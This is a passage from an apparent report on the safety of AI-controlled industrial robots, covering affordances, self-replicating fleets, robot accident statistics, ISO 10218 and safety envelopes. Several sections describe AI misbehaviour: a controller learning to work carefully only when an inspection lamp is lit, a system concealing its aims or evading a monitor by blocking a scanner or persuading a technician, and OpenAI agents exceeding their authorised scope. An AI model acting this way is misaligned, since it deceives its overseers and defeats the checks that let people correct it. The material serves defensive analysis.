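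*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, uses a different scale. It sorts uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a standard description of the levels of control in an industrial plant. Level 0 contains sensors and actuators, and levels 4 and 5 contain business networks. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5.

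The Purdue levels describe where a system sits in the plant, which is useful for network security but doesn't show how much harm the system could do. A language model in the purchasing office is far from any motor, but it may still rank higher on the ladder above than the controller of a fenced arm.

The two agencies are cautious about active control at any level. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Their guidance is for critical infrastructure such as dams and water treatment, so an ordinary factory could reasonably accept more automation in a fenced cell.

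The biggest changes from one step to the next are in who can stop the system. One person can stop a fenced robot arm by pressing a button. When a system buys materials, some of the people who would have to stop it work for other companies, and they see only an ordinary order from a customer who pays on time. When a system runs the power supply, the people who want to switch it off may depend on it for electricity.

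### Small changes with large effects

Two affordances that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A machine tool can only shape metal that people load into it, and a purchasing account can only order goods that people then unpack. A system with both, plus an arm to unpack the goods and load the metal, could make things that nobody asked for. Each new affordance forms a pair with every existing one, so the second adds one pair and the tenth adds nine. Most pairs are harmless, but testing each device separately would not reveal the dangerous ones.

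A change in how machines work together can raise risk even if no sensor or actuator is added. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that tighter coupling between actions raises the risk of cascading failure. For example, an arm might make one part a minute and put it in a rack that holds an hour's work for the next machine. If the arm starts making bad parts at noon, staff have until one o'clock to notice before the first one reaches the next machine. If a scheduling system had already removed the rack to save space, they would have about a minute, and nearly 60 bad parts could be in finished products by one o'clock.

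New information can also change what a system can do. Sharkey and colleagues note that a language model may pick up new skills from documents added to its prompt or to a database it consults. A planning system given the service manuals for every machine in the plant might become able to override a machine's settings, even if engineers had added no sensors or actuators.

A model can also have affordances during training. One that trains on a fixed set of recordings affects almost nothing while it learns, but one that learns from its own actions needs an environment to act in. A robot fleet that practises on a live production line already has most of the affordances of full production, even if its owner calls this training.

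Some additions lower risk. In the Siemens packaging trial, many failures came from a poor camera view, and a better-placed camera might have prevented some of them. A fair assessment of a new sensor should therefore count the accidents it would prevent.

### How a sensor can add risk without adding force

A camera exerts no force, but it can show where people are, when a hall is empty and which doors they leave open. Someone who broke into the network could use the footage to plan a theft or an attack. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that collecting a plant's operational data in one place also creates a risk, because an attacker can use the data to try to cause a particular physical effect. Temperature, pressure or flow readings can also reveal what a company is making. If developers train a model on these readings, traces may remain in the model long after the sensor is disconnected.

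The agencies recommend sending data out of the plant's control network without giving the AI system permanent access back into it. This arrangement suits a system that only predicts when a bearing will fail, but a system that controls machines needs a path back in. The arrangement also can't protect data that has already leaked.

A sensor can also undermine inspection. Suppose inspectors measure one part in 20, and a lamp at the station lights up when they are about to take the next part. Engineers then add a camera that has the lamp in view. If training rewards the controller only for parts that pass inspection, it may learn to work carefully when the lamp is on and quickly when it is off. The controller could learn this without any plan to deceive, because training favours whatever earns the reward.

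With invented numbers, suppose the controller makes no faulty parts when the lamp is on, but one part in ten is faulty when it is off. After 500 inspections without a fault, the $3/n$ rule for rare faults would suggest a fault rate below 0.6 percent. The true rate over all parts is

$$0.95 \times 0.10 = 9.5 \text{ percent}$$

Before the engineers added the camera, the inspected parts were a fair sample of all the parts. More inspections of the same kind wouldn't help, because the controller would work carefully on those parts too. The plant would have to hide the inspection lamp from the camera or choose which parts to inspect after the arm had finished with them.

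A more capable system could deliberately use the same information to hide its own aims, as Kokotajlo fears. The planned review of a new camera should therefore cover whether the camera works and what the controller could learn from it about its supervisors.

### When robots can replace themselves

The rung on which robots repair and build other robots has a threshold in it. Let $L$ be a robot's working life in hours, and let $h$ be the robot-hours needed to make and maintain its replacement. Their ratio is

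$$R = \frac{L}{h}$$

The fleet can grow if $R$ is above 1, but if $R$ is below 1 it shrinks even when the robots do nothing but build replacements. After $n$ generations, the fleet is $R^n$ times its original size.

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured $R$ for a real fleet. They are based on a starting fleet of 100 robots and a working life of 20,000 hours per robot.

| Robot-hours per replacement | $R$ | Robots after ten generations |
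|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.80 | 11 |
| 22,000 | 0.91 | 39 |
| 19,000 | 1.05 | 167 |
| 16,000 | 1.25 | 931 |
| 13,000 | 1.54 | about 7,400 |

The hours needed per replacement fall by 3,000 with each row. At 25,000 hours, the fleet shrinks to about 11 percent of its original size, and at 16,000 it grows about ninefold. An engineer who tracked only the hours per robot would see steady progress but no sign of the point where the fleet stopped shrinking and began to grow.

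Repair can push a fleet across the threshold without any new kind of actuator. If the owner of the fleet that needs 22,000 hours per replacement lets the robots change each other's worn joint motors, this might extend their working lives to 25,000 hours and add 1,000 hours of maintenance. $R$ would rise from 0.91 to 25,000/23,000, or 1.09. Coefficient Giving lists self-repair as a candidate for the robot capability that matters most for safety, along with dexterity, long periods of autonomy and coordination in swarms. The arithmetic gives some support to including self-repair, because longer working lives raise $R$, as faster assembly does.

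Growth just above the threshold can be slow. A robot that runs without a break uses up 20,000 hours in about 2.3 years, so ten generations take 23 years. At an $R$ of 1.25, the fleet doubles about every seven years if each generation replaces the last all at once, or every three and a half years if new robots start work as soon as they are finished. At the 2025 growth rate, people already double the world's stock of industrial robots about every eight years. Crossing the threshold would matter mainly because growth would no longer depend on human labour, even if it was no faster at first.

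$R$ also assumes that the robots spend all their time building replacements. If they spend only a share $s$ of it, the effective ratio is $sR$. At 16,000 hours per replacement, a fleet has to spend 80 percent of its time building replacements to stay the same size. An owner who keeps the robots busy with customers' orders therefore prevents them from multiplying, as long as the owner still controls the schedule. At 4,000 hours per replacement, 20 percent would be enough, and the owner might not notice the lost time.

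A high $R$ doesn't make up for missing parts, and it doesn't measure the human labour the fleet still needs. If every new robot takes 50 hours of a technician's time, 100 technicians who each work 2,000 hours a year can support at most 4,000 new robots a year, whatever $R$ is. An inspector would also have to measure human hours to know whether a fleet can grow without people.

### Counting the people still needed

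Cotra's full milestone, AI that could keep going after every person died, comes late. In her debate with Lee, she says weaker versions will probably be more useful for policy. They could measure how many people a given population of AI systems still needs, and whether those people must be experts or could just follow an AI's directions.

The number of people in an essential job and the time it takes to train a replacement both matter. Suppose a chain of automated plants still needs 10,000 people to fetch and carry, and 200 engineers to repair its chip-making machines. If the carriers stopped work, the owner could perhaps hire others within a week and have an AI direct them. Replacing the engineers could take years, so their refusal would be a much stronger check. But a government, a company or an AI could more easily bribe or threaten 200 people than 10,000. A useful record would give both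 figures for each essential job.

The number could also fall to zero quite suddenly. Lee told Cotra that if an AI civilisation needed only a thousand human-like bodies, it could manage with humanoids that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. Replacing them all without any repairs would take 52,000 robots a year. That is about three times Denain and Rivière's estimate of world humanoid output in 2025, and roughly a tenth of what they think the present supply of parts would allow. Ten million such bodies would require 520 million robots a year, which is far out of reach. Robots this unreliable therefore could not replace millions of workers, but they might replace the last thousand if they had the necessary skills.

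A government that waited for the count to fall to 1,000 could thus act too late. If AI systems need 20 million people now, consistent with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, and the number halves every year, it will reach one million in a little over four years and 1,000 about ten years after that. A warning level of one million would then leave time to negotiate rules. If the count fell tenfold each year instead, that warning would come only three years before the count reached 1,000.

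Cotra expects a period in which nobody can be sure whether AI systems have become self-sufficient. AI would do most of the research and development and many robots would be in use, but people would still do some tasks throughout the chain, and it would be unclear how replaceable those people were. Strikes, holidays and epidemics would be better evidence than job titles, because they show which absences stop production and how soon. Governments could also ask plants to run for a week without a particular group of workers and report every stoppage.

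Lee would track the number of humanoids, since he expects specialised machines to leave people an essential share of the work. Cotra replied that much of the fall in human labour might come from specialised machines anyway. Counting workers instead of robots would show the fall whichever kind of machine caused it. It would not reveal lesser dangers, though, because a plant that still depends on 500 workers can injure one of them or ship thousands of faulty brakes.

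### Taking a step back

Expanding AI control gradually also requires that people can withdraw it after a bad result. In 2026, some of OpenAI's software agents exceeded their authorised scope and the company withdrew access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the pause as the second in three months. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, OpenAI had likewise restored only limited access to a long-running model, with added monitoring.

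These cases show that a developer can take back affordances and return only some of them, and that one round of repairs may not prevent the next failure. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It covered training and internal use, so it mostly interrupted the company's own research.

An 11-day stop would be harder for a factory. A plant that makes 1,000 washing machines a day and keeps 5,000 in stock would lose 11,000 machines of production and leave orders for 6,000 unfilled if it had no other way to run. Workers may lose wages, and suppliers may have to stop too. The manager, the union and the town would all have reasons to want the controller switched back on before anyone understood the fault.

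Now suppose the plant can keep running at 60 percent of normal output by going back to its old robot programs and manual work. It makes 400 fewer machines a day, or 4,400 fewer in all, and the stock covers the whole shortfall, so customers notice nothing. Most of the staff stay at work.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance what level of performance will trigger the switch. They also warn that workers who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need then. A plant could maintain those skills by running without the controller one day a month. In the washing machine example, each practice day would reduce output by 400 machines, and a competitor that skipped the practice would avoid that loss until its own controller failed.

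Withdrawing access stops further actions but can't undo earlier ones. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A factory would have to trace and recall faulty products, and might still have to pay for orders its AI system had placed. Robots the system had already built would remain after it lost permission to build more, so someone would have to keep track of them and be able to switch them off.

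## How industrial robots are made safe, and with what results

Factories have about fifty years of experience in stopping robots and keeping people away from them. Engineers and regulators developed many of these methods after robots had killed people. Few people now die in robot accidents, but the records are too sparse to show exactly how much the safety rules have helped.

### Three early deaths

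Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, was the first person known to have died in a robot accident. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* dates his death to 25 January 1979, while Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals gave the date as 26 January. A robotic system that fetched parts from storage was running slowly, so Williams reportedly climbed into the rack to get them himself. Sullivan wrote that he went in to investigate a malfunction. Either way, he entered the one-ton robot's working space while it could still move, and its arm struck him in the head. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes.

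His family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay them \$10 million. Litton paid a settlement and tried to recover the money from Ford. In 1989 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that it could not, so Litton bore the cost of the settlement.

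In July 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Japan, climbed over a fence to work on a robot that was still running. The robot pushed him into a grinding machine, and he died. Press accounts reported that opening the gate would have cut the power, but nothing detected a person climbing over the fence.

In July 1984 a die-casting operator died in the first robot fatality that NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, investigated. His robot took hot castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and loaded them into a press. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a safety rail with an interlocked gate, but there was an 81-centimetre gap between the gate and the die-casting machine and a 48-centimetre gap at the other end of the rail. The operator either climbed the rail or walked through one of the gaps.

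The robot trapped him against a steel pole that the plant had installed as a safeguard to limit the arm's movement. In another account of the case, the CDC reports that the robot stalled and kept pressing on his chest until his heart stopped. He died five days later. The medical examiner found no physical signs of crush injury, so the robot had killed him by holding him against the pole, without hitting him very hard.

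### From removing a hazard to locking out the power

Modern practice starts with a risk assessment. Before a plant installs a robot, engineers list every task that people will do near it, including cleaning and clearing jams. For each task, they estimate how badly someone could get hurt, how often people will be exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way.

They then reduce the risks in a fixed order. They first try to design the hazard out, then add guards and other protective devices, and rely on warnings and training only for what remains. Suppose castings jam in a chute inside the cell ten times a shift. Widening the chute might end the jams, and moving it outside the fence would let workers clear them safely. A fence alone would still leave workers a reason to go inside, and a warning sign would protect them even less.

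Engineers call the switch on a cell's gate an interlock. Closing the gate must not restart the robot, because someone may still be inside. A worker has to press a separate reset button outside the fence, with a clear view of the cell. Where parts have to pass in and out all day, a plant may use a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when something breaks one of them.

An emergency stop is for cases where these measures have failed. It works only if someone sees the danger and can reach the button. It would have done little for Williams, who was alone and had no time to react.

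Lockout is the main protection during maintenance. The worker turns off the power at an isolating switch, padlocks the switch in the off position and keeps the key. If several people are working on the machine, each adds a lock. They release any stored energy, such as compressed air or a raised arm that could fall, and then try to start the machine to confirm that it won't run. An emergency stop or an open gate can't replace lockout, because a colleague who doesn't know someone is inside could reset it.

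Some jobs, such as teaching a robot new positions, require the robot to have power. For these, the worker switches the robot to a slow manual mode and holds an enabling device, usually a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the worker lets go or grips harder, as frightened people often do.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

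An interlock doesn't protect anyone if its switch has failed, so engineers build each safety function to a stated reliability. A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, defines five performance levels (PL) by the average rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that would stop a safety function from working when needed.

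| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average running time between them |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These rates look very low for a single robot but less so for a large plant. If 100 robots run around the clock, they accumulate 876,000 hours a year. With one safety function each, at the weakest rate that PL d allows, the plant should expect

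$$876{,}000 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.9$$

dangerous failures a year. Such a failure injures someone only if that person relies on the function before anyone discovers the fault. Designers shorten this period by duplicating the circuits and comparing them. If one contact on a gate signals "open" and the other "closed", the robot stops.

Performance levels measure the reliability of the control system, not of the whole safety arrangement. At the die-casting plant, the operator could still have walked around the gate even if its switch had been perfectly reliable.

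### ISO 10218 and its 2025 revision

The main international standard for industrial robot safety is ISO 10218. ISO published a thorough revision in February 2025, replacing the 2011 edition. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application and its cell. The division is necessary because an arm alone is not a complete machine, and the same arm might be fairly harmless or deadly depending on whether it is fitted with a foam gripper or a blade.

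IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, who sits on robot safety standards committees, explains the main changes. The 2011 edition generally required PL d for every safety-related control function, with a design in which no single fault could disable it. Part 2 now lists nearly every safety function a robot application might have and gives each a default level. The default is PL d for a protective stop (such as the one a gate triggers), the enabling device, and the limit of 250 millimetres a second on reduced speed.

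The emergency stop defaults to only PL c, a lower level than the protective stop. This is because workers rely on the protective stop for their safety each time they open the gate, but should rarely need the emergency stop.

Designers may depart from the defaults if they carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment. This lets them spend money where reliability matters most. It also relies more on the judgement of a company that may save money by choosing a lower level.

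The revision also divides robots into two classes. Class I robots are too weak to pose a significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only PL b. According to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, Part 1 sets out a test of the maximum force such a robot can exert. All other industrial robots are Class II.

Another addition is a "normal stop", which must halt the robot without making it drop its load. It is for uses such as the end of a shift, and Umbreit writes that it is partly meant to keep workers from misusing the emergency stop for the same purpose. New requirements also cover cybersecurity where it affects safety.

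Part 2 is now more than 250 pages long. The Robot Report notes its emphasis on risk assessment, which makes sense because no list of rules could cover every combination of robot, tool and workpiece. But a small company without a safety specialist may struggle to apply Part 2.

In September 2026 the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive. A manufacturer that follows them can now presume that its robot meets the legal safety requirements they cover. Part 1 does not cover robots outside industry, including military, surgical and consumer robots. ISO (2025) also excludes places open to the public from Part 2.

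### Robots that share space with people

Fences get in the way when a person and a robot have to work on the same product. ISO published rules for this kind of shared work in 2016 as a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has now moved them into ISO 10218. The rules cover three methods. In hand-guided control, a worker leads the arm. The other two allow the robot to move by itself near people, either by keeping a safe distance or by limiting the harm contact can do.

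The method that keeps a distance is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how close people are, and the robot must be able to stop before anyone reaches it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, and $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop. $B$ is how far the robot travels while braking. $C$ is an allowance for a hand reaching in before the sensor detects it and for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. The 2016 specification splits $C$ into three terms, so its formula has six terms in all.

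Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The allowance is also 0.2 metres:

- The person walks for the whole 0.5 seconds and covers 0.8 metres.
- The robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake.
- Braking adds 0.2 metres, and the allowance another 0.2.

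$$S = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 \text{ metres}$$

Most of the required distance is what the person walks before the robot stops, so a faster stop shortens the person's part as well as the robot's. If the robot moved at 2.0 metres a second and braked just as hard, it would take 0.8 seconds and 0.8 metres to stop, and the required distance would double to about 2.6 metres. Each extra tenth of a second in reaction time adds 26 centimetres at the original speeds. The calculation assumes that the sensors detect everyone, and the distance does not protect anyone from a casting that flies out of the gripper.

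Power and force limiting lets a robot touch people but restricts how much force and pressure it may apply. The rules treat a push that the person can move away from differently from a clamped hand. The 1984 death shows why this distinction matters. Force limits usually matter most for broad contact with the arm, while pressure limits matter most for sharp tools and workpieces, because a small force on an edge can cut.

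### Deaths in the United States

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the most detailed count of deaths. Larry Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched the descriptions in the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match. He confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year.

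Thirty-four of the deaths involved stationary robots, the traditional factory type, and seven involved mobile ones. In 32 cases the description mentioned a robot hitting or trapping the person while moving under its own power. Manufacturing accounted for 32 deaths, including 12 in plants that made vehicles and other transport equipment. Ohio and Michigan, where the car industry is concentrated, had six deaths each.

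At least 24 of the 41 people died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. Layne could identify the kind of maintenance in 17 cases, and 12 of these involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Workers may expect such tasks to take only a moment. In one case that state investigators examined, an injection moulding machine started a cycle while a man was on top of its robot looking for his tools. In another, a laser-guided forklift started moving again and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

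J. J. Keller's *Workplace fatalities fell 4 percent in 2024 as overdose deaths declined* (2026) reports 5,070 fatal work injuries in the United States in 2024. At Layne's average rate, robots would account for about one in 3,000 of those deaths.

A death rate per robot is harder to calculate. EHS Today's *OSHA, Trade Group Update Safety Guide for Working with Robots* reports more than 310,000 industrial robots in US factories, citing a 2021 industry report. Layne counted nine deaths from 2013 to 2017, or 1.8 a year. With that many robots, the rate would be about 0.6 deaths a year per 100,000 robots. The real rate for those years was probably higher because there were fewer robots then, but some of the deaths involved mobile machines that the industry figure leaves out.

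The number of deaths also depends on what counts as a robot. NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That is about 50% more than Layne found over a slightly longer period. Layne thinks his figure is probably too low, because his search depended on a few keywords and some descriptions were very short.

There seems to be no national count of robot-related deaths after 2017. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* attributes this to the lack of standard injury codes for robots, which makes accidents hard to find in the records. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has since revised its codes, starting with data for 2023, so case details from then on are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

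### Injuries that people survived

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) analysed the reports of severe injuries that US employers must file with OSHA and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, just under ten a year. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which mostly resulted in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, a larger share than in the deaths Layne studied. The paper recommends guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or finger, since a system that detects only whole people may miss the body part in danger.

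The largest set of cases comes from Ohio. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims, about 54 a year. About 85 percent were minor, with no more than seven days off work. Six people were left permanently unable to work, and their claims made up about half of the total cost of \$8.3 million.

Many of these injuries would have happened even with a better fence. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts or loading a machine, caused 21 percent of claims. Falls, slips and trips caused 11 percent of claims but 30 percent of the cost. In at least 202 cases, the robot had no power. Temporary workers from staffing agencies made 98 of the claims. Suresh and colleagues point out that such workers often lack safety training and don't know the workplace well.

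Suresh and colleagues classed three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, meaning that people were working with a robot on tasks such as welding and assembly. Modern collaborative robots did not necessarily cause these accidents, since the category includes some from 2001, before ISO published its rules for shared space in 2016.

Yearly claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years, and manufacturing claims fell by 66 percent, from 68 to 23. Suresh and colleagues think better standards may have helped, which is plausible because Ohio plants were probably using more robots by the end. But the researchers had no reliable employee numbers, so they could not calculate claim rates. Fewer factory workers, less willingness to make claims and the 2020 closures could also explain part of the fall.

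*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, between 27 and 49 a year. More than 95 percent happened in manufacturing. The Korean total is almost five times the American count of severe accidents, but it may include much milder injuries, so it doesn't show that Korean plants are more dangerous.

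Counts of robot accidents also leave out the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. ITIF (2025), a US technology policy institute, describes a Sapienza University of Rome study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries from 2011 to 2019. A 10 percent rise in the number of robots per worker was associated with 1.96 percent fewer injuries of all kinds and 0.07 percent fewer deaths. The effect on deaths is so small that it could easily be zero.

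The benefit was larger in high-technology industries and in countries with strong protection for workers. Suresh and colleagues also cite research in developing countries that found more injuries in the first years of robot use and fewer later, as safety regulation took effect.

### What the records can't show about causes

Most accident descriptions are only a few sentences long. In Ohio, 55 percent of them did not show whether the robot was in a cage, so it is impossible to tell how many people got past a fence and how many worked where there was none. A sudden movement caused by a software fault may also look the same in the record as a programmed movement that caught someone by surprise.

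Layne found maintenance mentioned in the descriptions of 42 percent of deaths in the first half of the period he studied and 73 percent in the second. Maintenance may have become more dangerous, but the descriptions also became more detailed, which could explain the whole rise.

Nobody has recorded how many hours people spend on each task, either. Suppose maintenance accounts for 5 percent of the time people spend near robots. With 24 deaths during maintenance and 17 at other times, an hour of maintenance would be

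$$\frac{24/5}{17/95} \approx 27$$

times as dangerous as an hour of other work. If it accounts for 30 percent of the time, the ratio falls to about 3. The deaths show that maintenance is where protection most often fails, but not how risky an hour of it is.

### How rules followed accidents

In December 1984, five months after the die-casting operator's accident, NIOSH published advice on preventing robot injuries. The US standard for industrial robots, R15.06, dates from 1982, according to Suresh and colleagues. Its 1999 edition set out a structured method for assessing hazards, and the 2012 edition aligned it with ISO 10218. The timing fits the idea that accidents prompted the rules, but the rapid spread of robots in the 1980s would have been a reason to write them anyway.

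Investigators can learn a lot from accidents with programmed robots. The arm at the die-casting plant repeated the same 27 steps every minute, so investigators could work out where it had been and measure the gaps in the rail. Other plants could check their own rails with a tape measure. Closing a gap was a lasting fix because the robot did not start reaching people by another route.

The damage was also local, because a fault in one cell did not spread to the next factory. A death was terrible for the family and the plant, but every other plant had time to act. The harm was obvious, and a court could order the manufacturer to pay for it. Committees could therefore take years over each revision, and the last two editions of ISO 10218 were published 14 years apart.

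Layne counted 9, 9, 7 and 9 deaths in successive five-year periods after 1997. The number of robots was growing, so the risk per robot probably fell, but people continued to die much as Williams and Urada had, by approaching a machine that could still move.

Locking out the power before clearing a jam was a well-known remedy by then, but it takes time. If clearing a jam takes 30 seconds and the lockout takes ten minutes, a worker who follows the rules through ten jams loses more than an hour and a half of production in a shift. Some workers will skip the lockout, especially if their supervisor is tracking output. More training helps less than preventing jams or letting workers clear them from outside the robot's work area, which is why engineers try to remove a hazard before they guard against it.

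Accidents are less likely to stay local when robots are networked. A broken gate switch affects one cell, but an intruder who changed a speed limit over a network could affect every robot on it. Several plants might then have the same accident on the same day, before any of them could warn the others. The cybersecurity requirements in the 2025 revision are the robot standard's first attempt to address this risk.

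## Does industrial robot safety still work when the controller learns?

Engineers developed the safety rules for factory robots around machines that repeat a program. To assess a robot cell, they make assumptions about how the robot will behave, how it will fail and what happens when it stops. A learned controller breaks some of these assumptions but hardly affects others.

### Six assumptions

| Assumption | With a learned controller |
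|---|---|
| The task is known | Holds for one job in one cell, but not for a robot that gets new kinds of work every day |
| The layout is fixed | Holds inside a fence, but not for robots that move between stations |
| Faults are random and independent | Fails badly, because copies of a model share its errors |
| Stopping is safe | Holds for an arm with brakes, but not for a walking robot |
| Harm stays local | Fails when many robots share a model or a network |
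| The machine has no plan of its own | Probably holds for today's arm controllers, but nobody can guarantee it for much more capable systems |

A fence can still protect people when the arm's task isn't known in advance. Engineers can't list the movements a learned controller will make, but they can assume the worst case, where the arm reaches any point its joints allow at its highest speed, and put the fence outside that range. The cell takes up more floor space, but the people outside it are as safe as before.

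The assumption about faults is harder to replace. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety (the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly), distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. A random failure occurs when a component such as a switch wears out. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the product's design or manufacture, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Most of a trained model's errors are systematic.

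Duplication protects well against random failures and poorly against systematic ones. Suppose each of two detectors misses an approaching person once in 1,000 times. If a share $\beta$ of each detector's misses has a cause that affects both, the chance that both miss the person is

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2, \qquad p = 0.001$$

If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their misses have no shared causes, both miss one person in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as dim light, both miss about one in 10,000. Two copies of the same model that receive the same picture always fail together, so both miss one in 1,000 and the second copy adds no protection.

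ISO/IEC warns that continuously retraining a model to improve it undermines earlier testing, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Training on more and more ordinary cases can also make a model worse at rare ones. A controller trained on thousands of bins of castings might become faster at picking them but less reliable when someone has left a glove in the bin.

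A shared model can also spread harm, because a faulty update sent to 500 arms overnight may leave all of them with the same fault the next morning. A company could reduce this risk by updating five arms first and waiting a week, though a rare fault might take longer to appear.

### A safety layer that doesn't rely on the controller

Safety engineers don't need to know what the controller will do if separate equipment, such as a gate switch that cuts the power, can prevent every dangerous movement.

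A safety envelope applies the same idea while the robot is working. It is a set of limits on position, speed and force, and the learned controller may do anything within them. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes the next movement.
2. A monitor calculates whether the robot could still stop inside the limits after making that movement. The monitor contains nothing learned, and it is simple enough for engineers to verify, which means checking that it gives the right answer in every situation it was designed for.
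3. If the robot could still stop, the movement goes to the motors.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the movement, and a simple backup controller brakes the robot.

Suppose an arm must not cross a line beside a walkway. It is a distance $d$ from the line, and the controller proposes to move towards it at speed $v$ for the next $T$ seconds. If the brakes slow the arm at a rate $a$, the monitor accepts the movement only if

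$$d - vT \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The left side is the distance that would remain after the movement, and the right side is the distance the arm needs to stop. At 1 metre a second, with brakes that slow it by 2.5 metres a second every second, the arm needs 20 centimetres. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the arm covers 5 centimetres per step:

| Distance to the line | Distance left after the proposed movement | Result |
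|---|---|---|
| 32 cm | 27 cm | Accepted |
| 27 cm | 22 cm | Accepted |
| 22 cm | 17 cm | Rejected, and the backup brakes the arm |

The arm stops after 20 centimetres, 2 centimetres short of the line. The monitor allows a movement only if the backup could still stop the arm afterwards, so the backup always has enough room. This check doesn't depend on why the controller chose the movement.

The guarantee depends on the figures the engineers enter. If the arm was carrying a heavy casting and slowed by only 2 metres per second every second, it would need 25 centimetres to stop and would cross the line by 3 centimetres. Engineers therefore have to use the weakest braking they expect under the heaviest load. The monitor must also have the correct position of everything that moves. If it tracks only the gripper, the far end of a long steel bar the arm is carrying could still swing over the walkway.

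ISO/IEC's measures for controlling AI systems include both parts of this design: mechanisms that detect when to switch away from the AI, and a supervision function that keeps behaviour within safe limits.

A bad controller can still make an accident more likely, even with a good monitor. Suppose the monitor suffers one dangerous failure per million hours and engineers test it once a year. A failure then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the monitor is out of order about 0.44 percent of the time. If the arm approaches a limit dangerously once every ten years, the expected number of unprotected approaches is

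$$0.1 \times 0.0044 = 0.00044 \text{ a year}$$

If the arm does so every day, almost every failure of the monitor will lead to an unprotected approach before the yearly test. That comes to 0.0088 unprotected approaches per cell each year, 20 times as many. In a company with 1,000 such cells, the total would rise from about one every two years to nearly nine a year. Plants therefore have to count how often the monitor steps in, and treat a rise as a fault in the controller even if nobody was in danger.

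### What an envelope leaves out

A safety envelope limits a robot's motion and energy, but not what the plant makes, orders or ships. To stop an arm from assembling an unapproved machine, a monitor would have to recognise products and identify their purpose, which would make it too complicated for engineers to verify the way they verify an envelope monitor.

Simple limits can cover part of the gap. A plant can restrict its purchasing system to a list of approved parts, block unknown network connections and have a person release each shipment. But a limit of \$1,000 per order would still allow 50 orders of \$900, so the plant would also need a weekly limit. A list of approved parts would still allow unusual products made of ordinary parts. An envelope gives strong protection for a fenced arm and for most linked cells, but little once the system can choose what to build and buy.

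An envelope is useful even against a system that conceals its aims, as Kokotajlo fears one might, because the brakes work the same way whatever the reason for the movement. But such a system might try to get around the monitor, for instance by putting a box in front of a scanner or persuading a technician to raise a speed limit. People have already deliberately induced robots controlled by language models to take unsafe actions. The learned controller should therefore have no access to the monitor's settings, and a blocked scanner should stop the robot.

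Training could also lead a controller to exploit some of the same gaps without planning to, as with the inspection lamp. If the monitor ignored the far end of a steel bar, a controller rewarded for speed might learn to swing bars across the walkway.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

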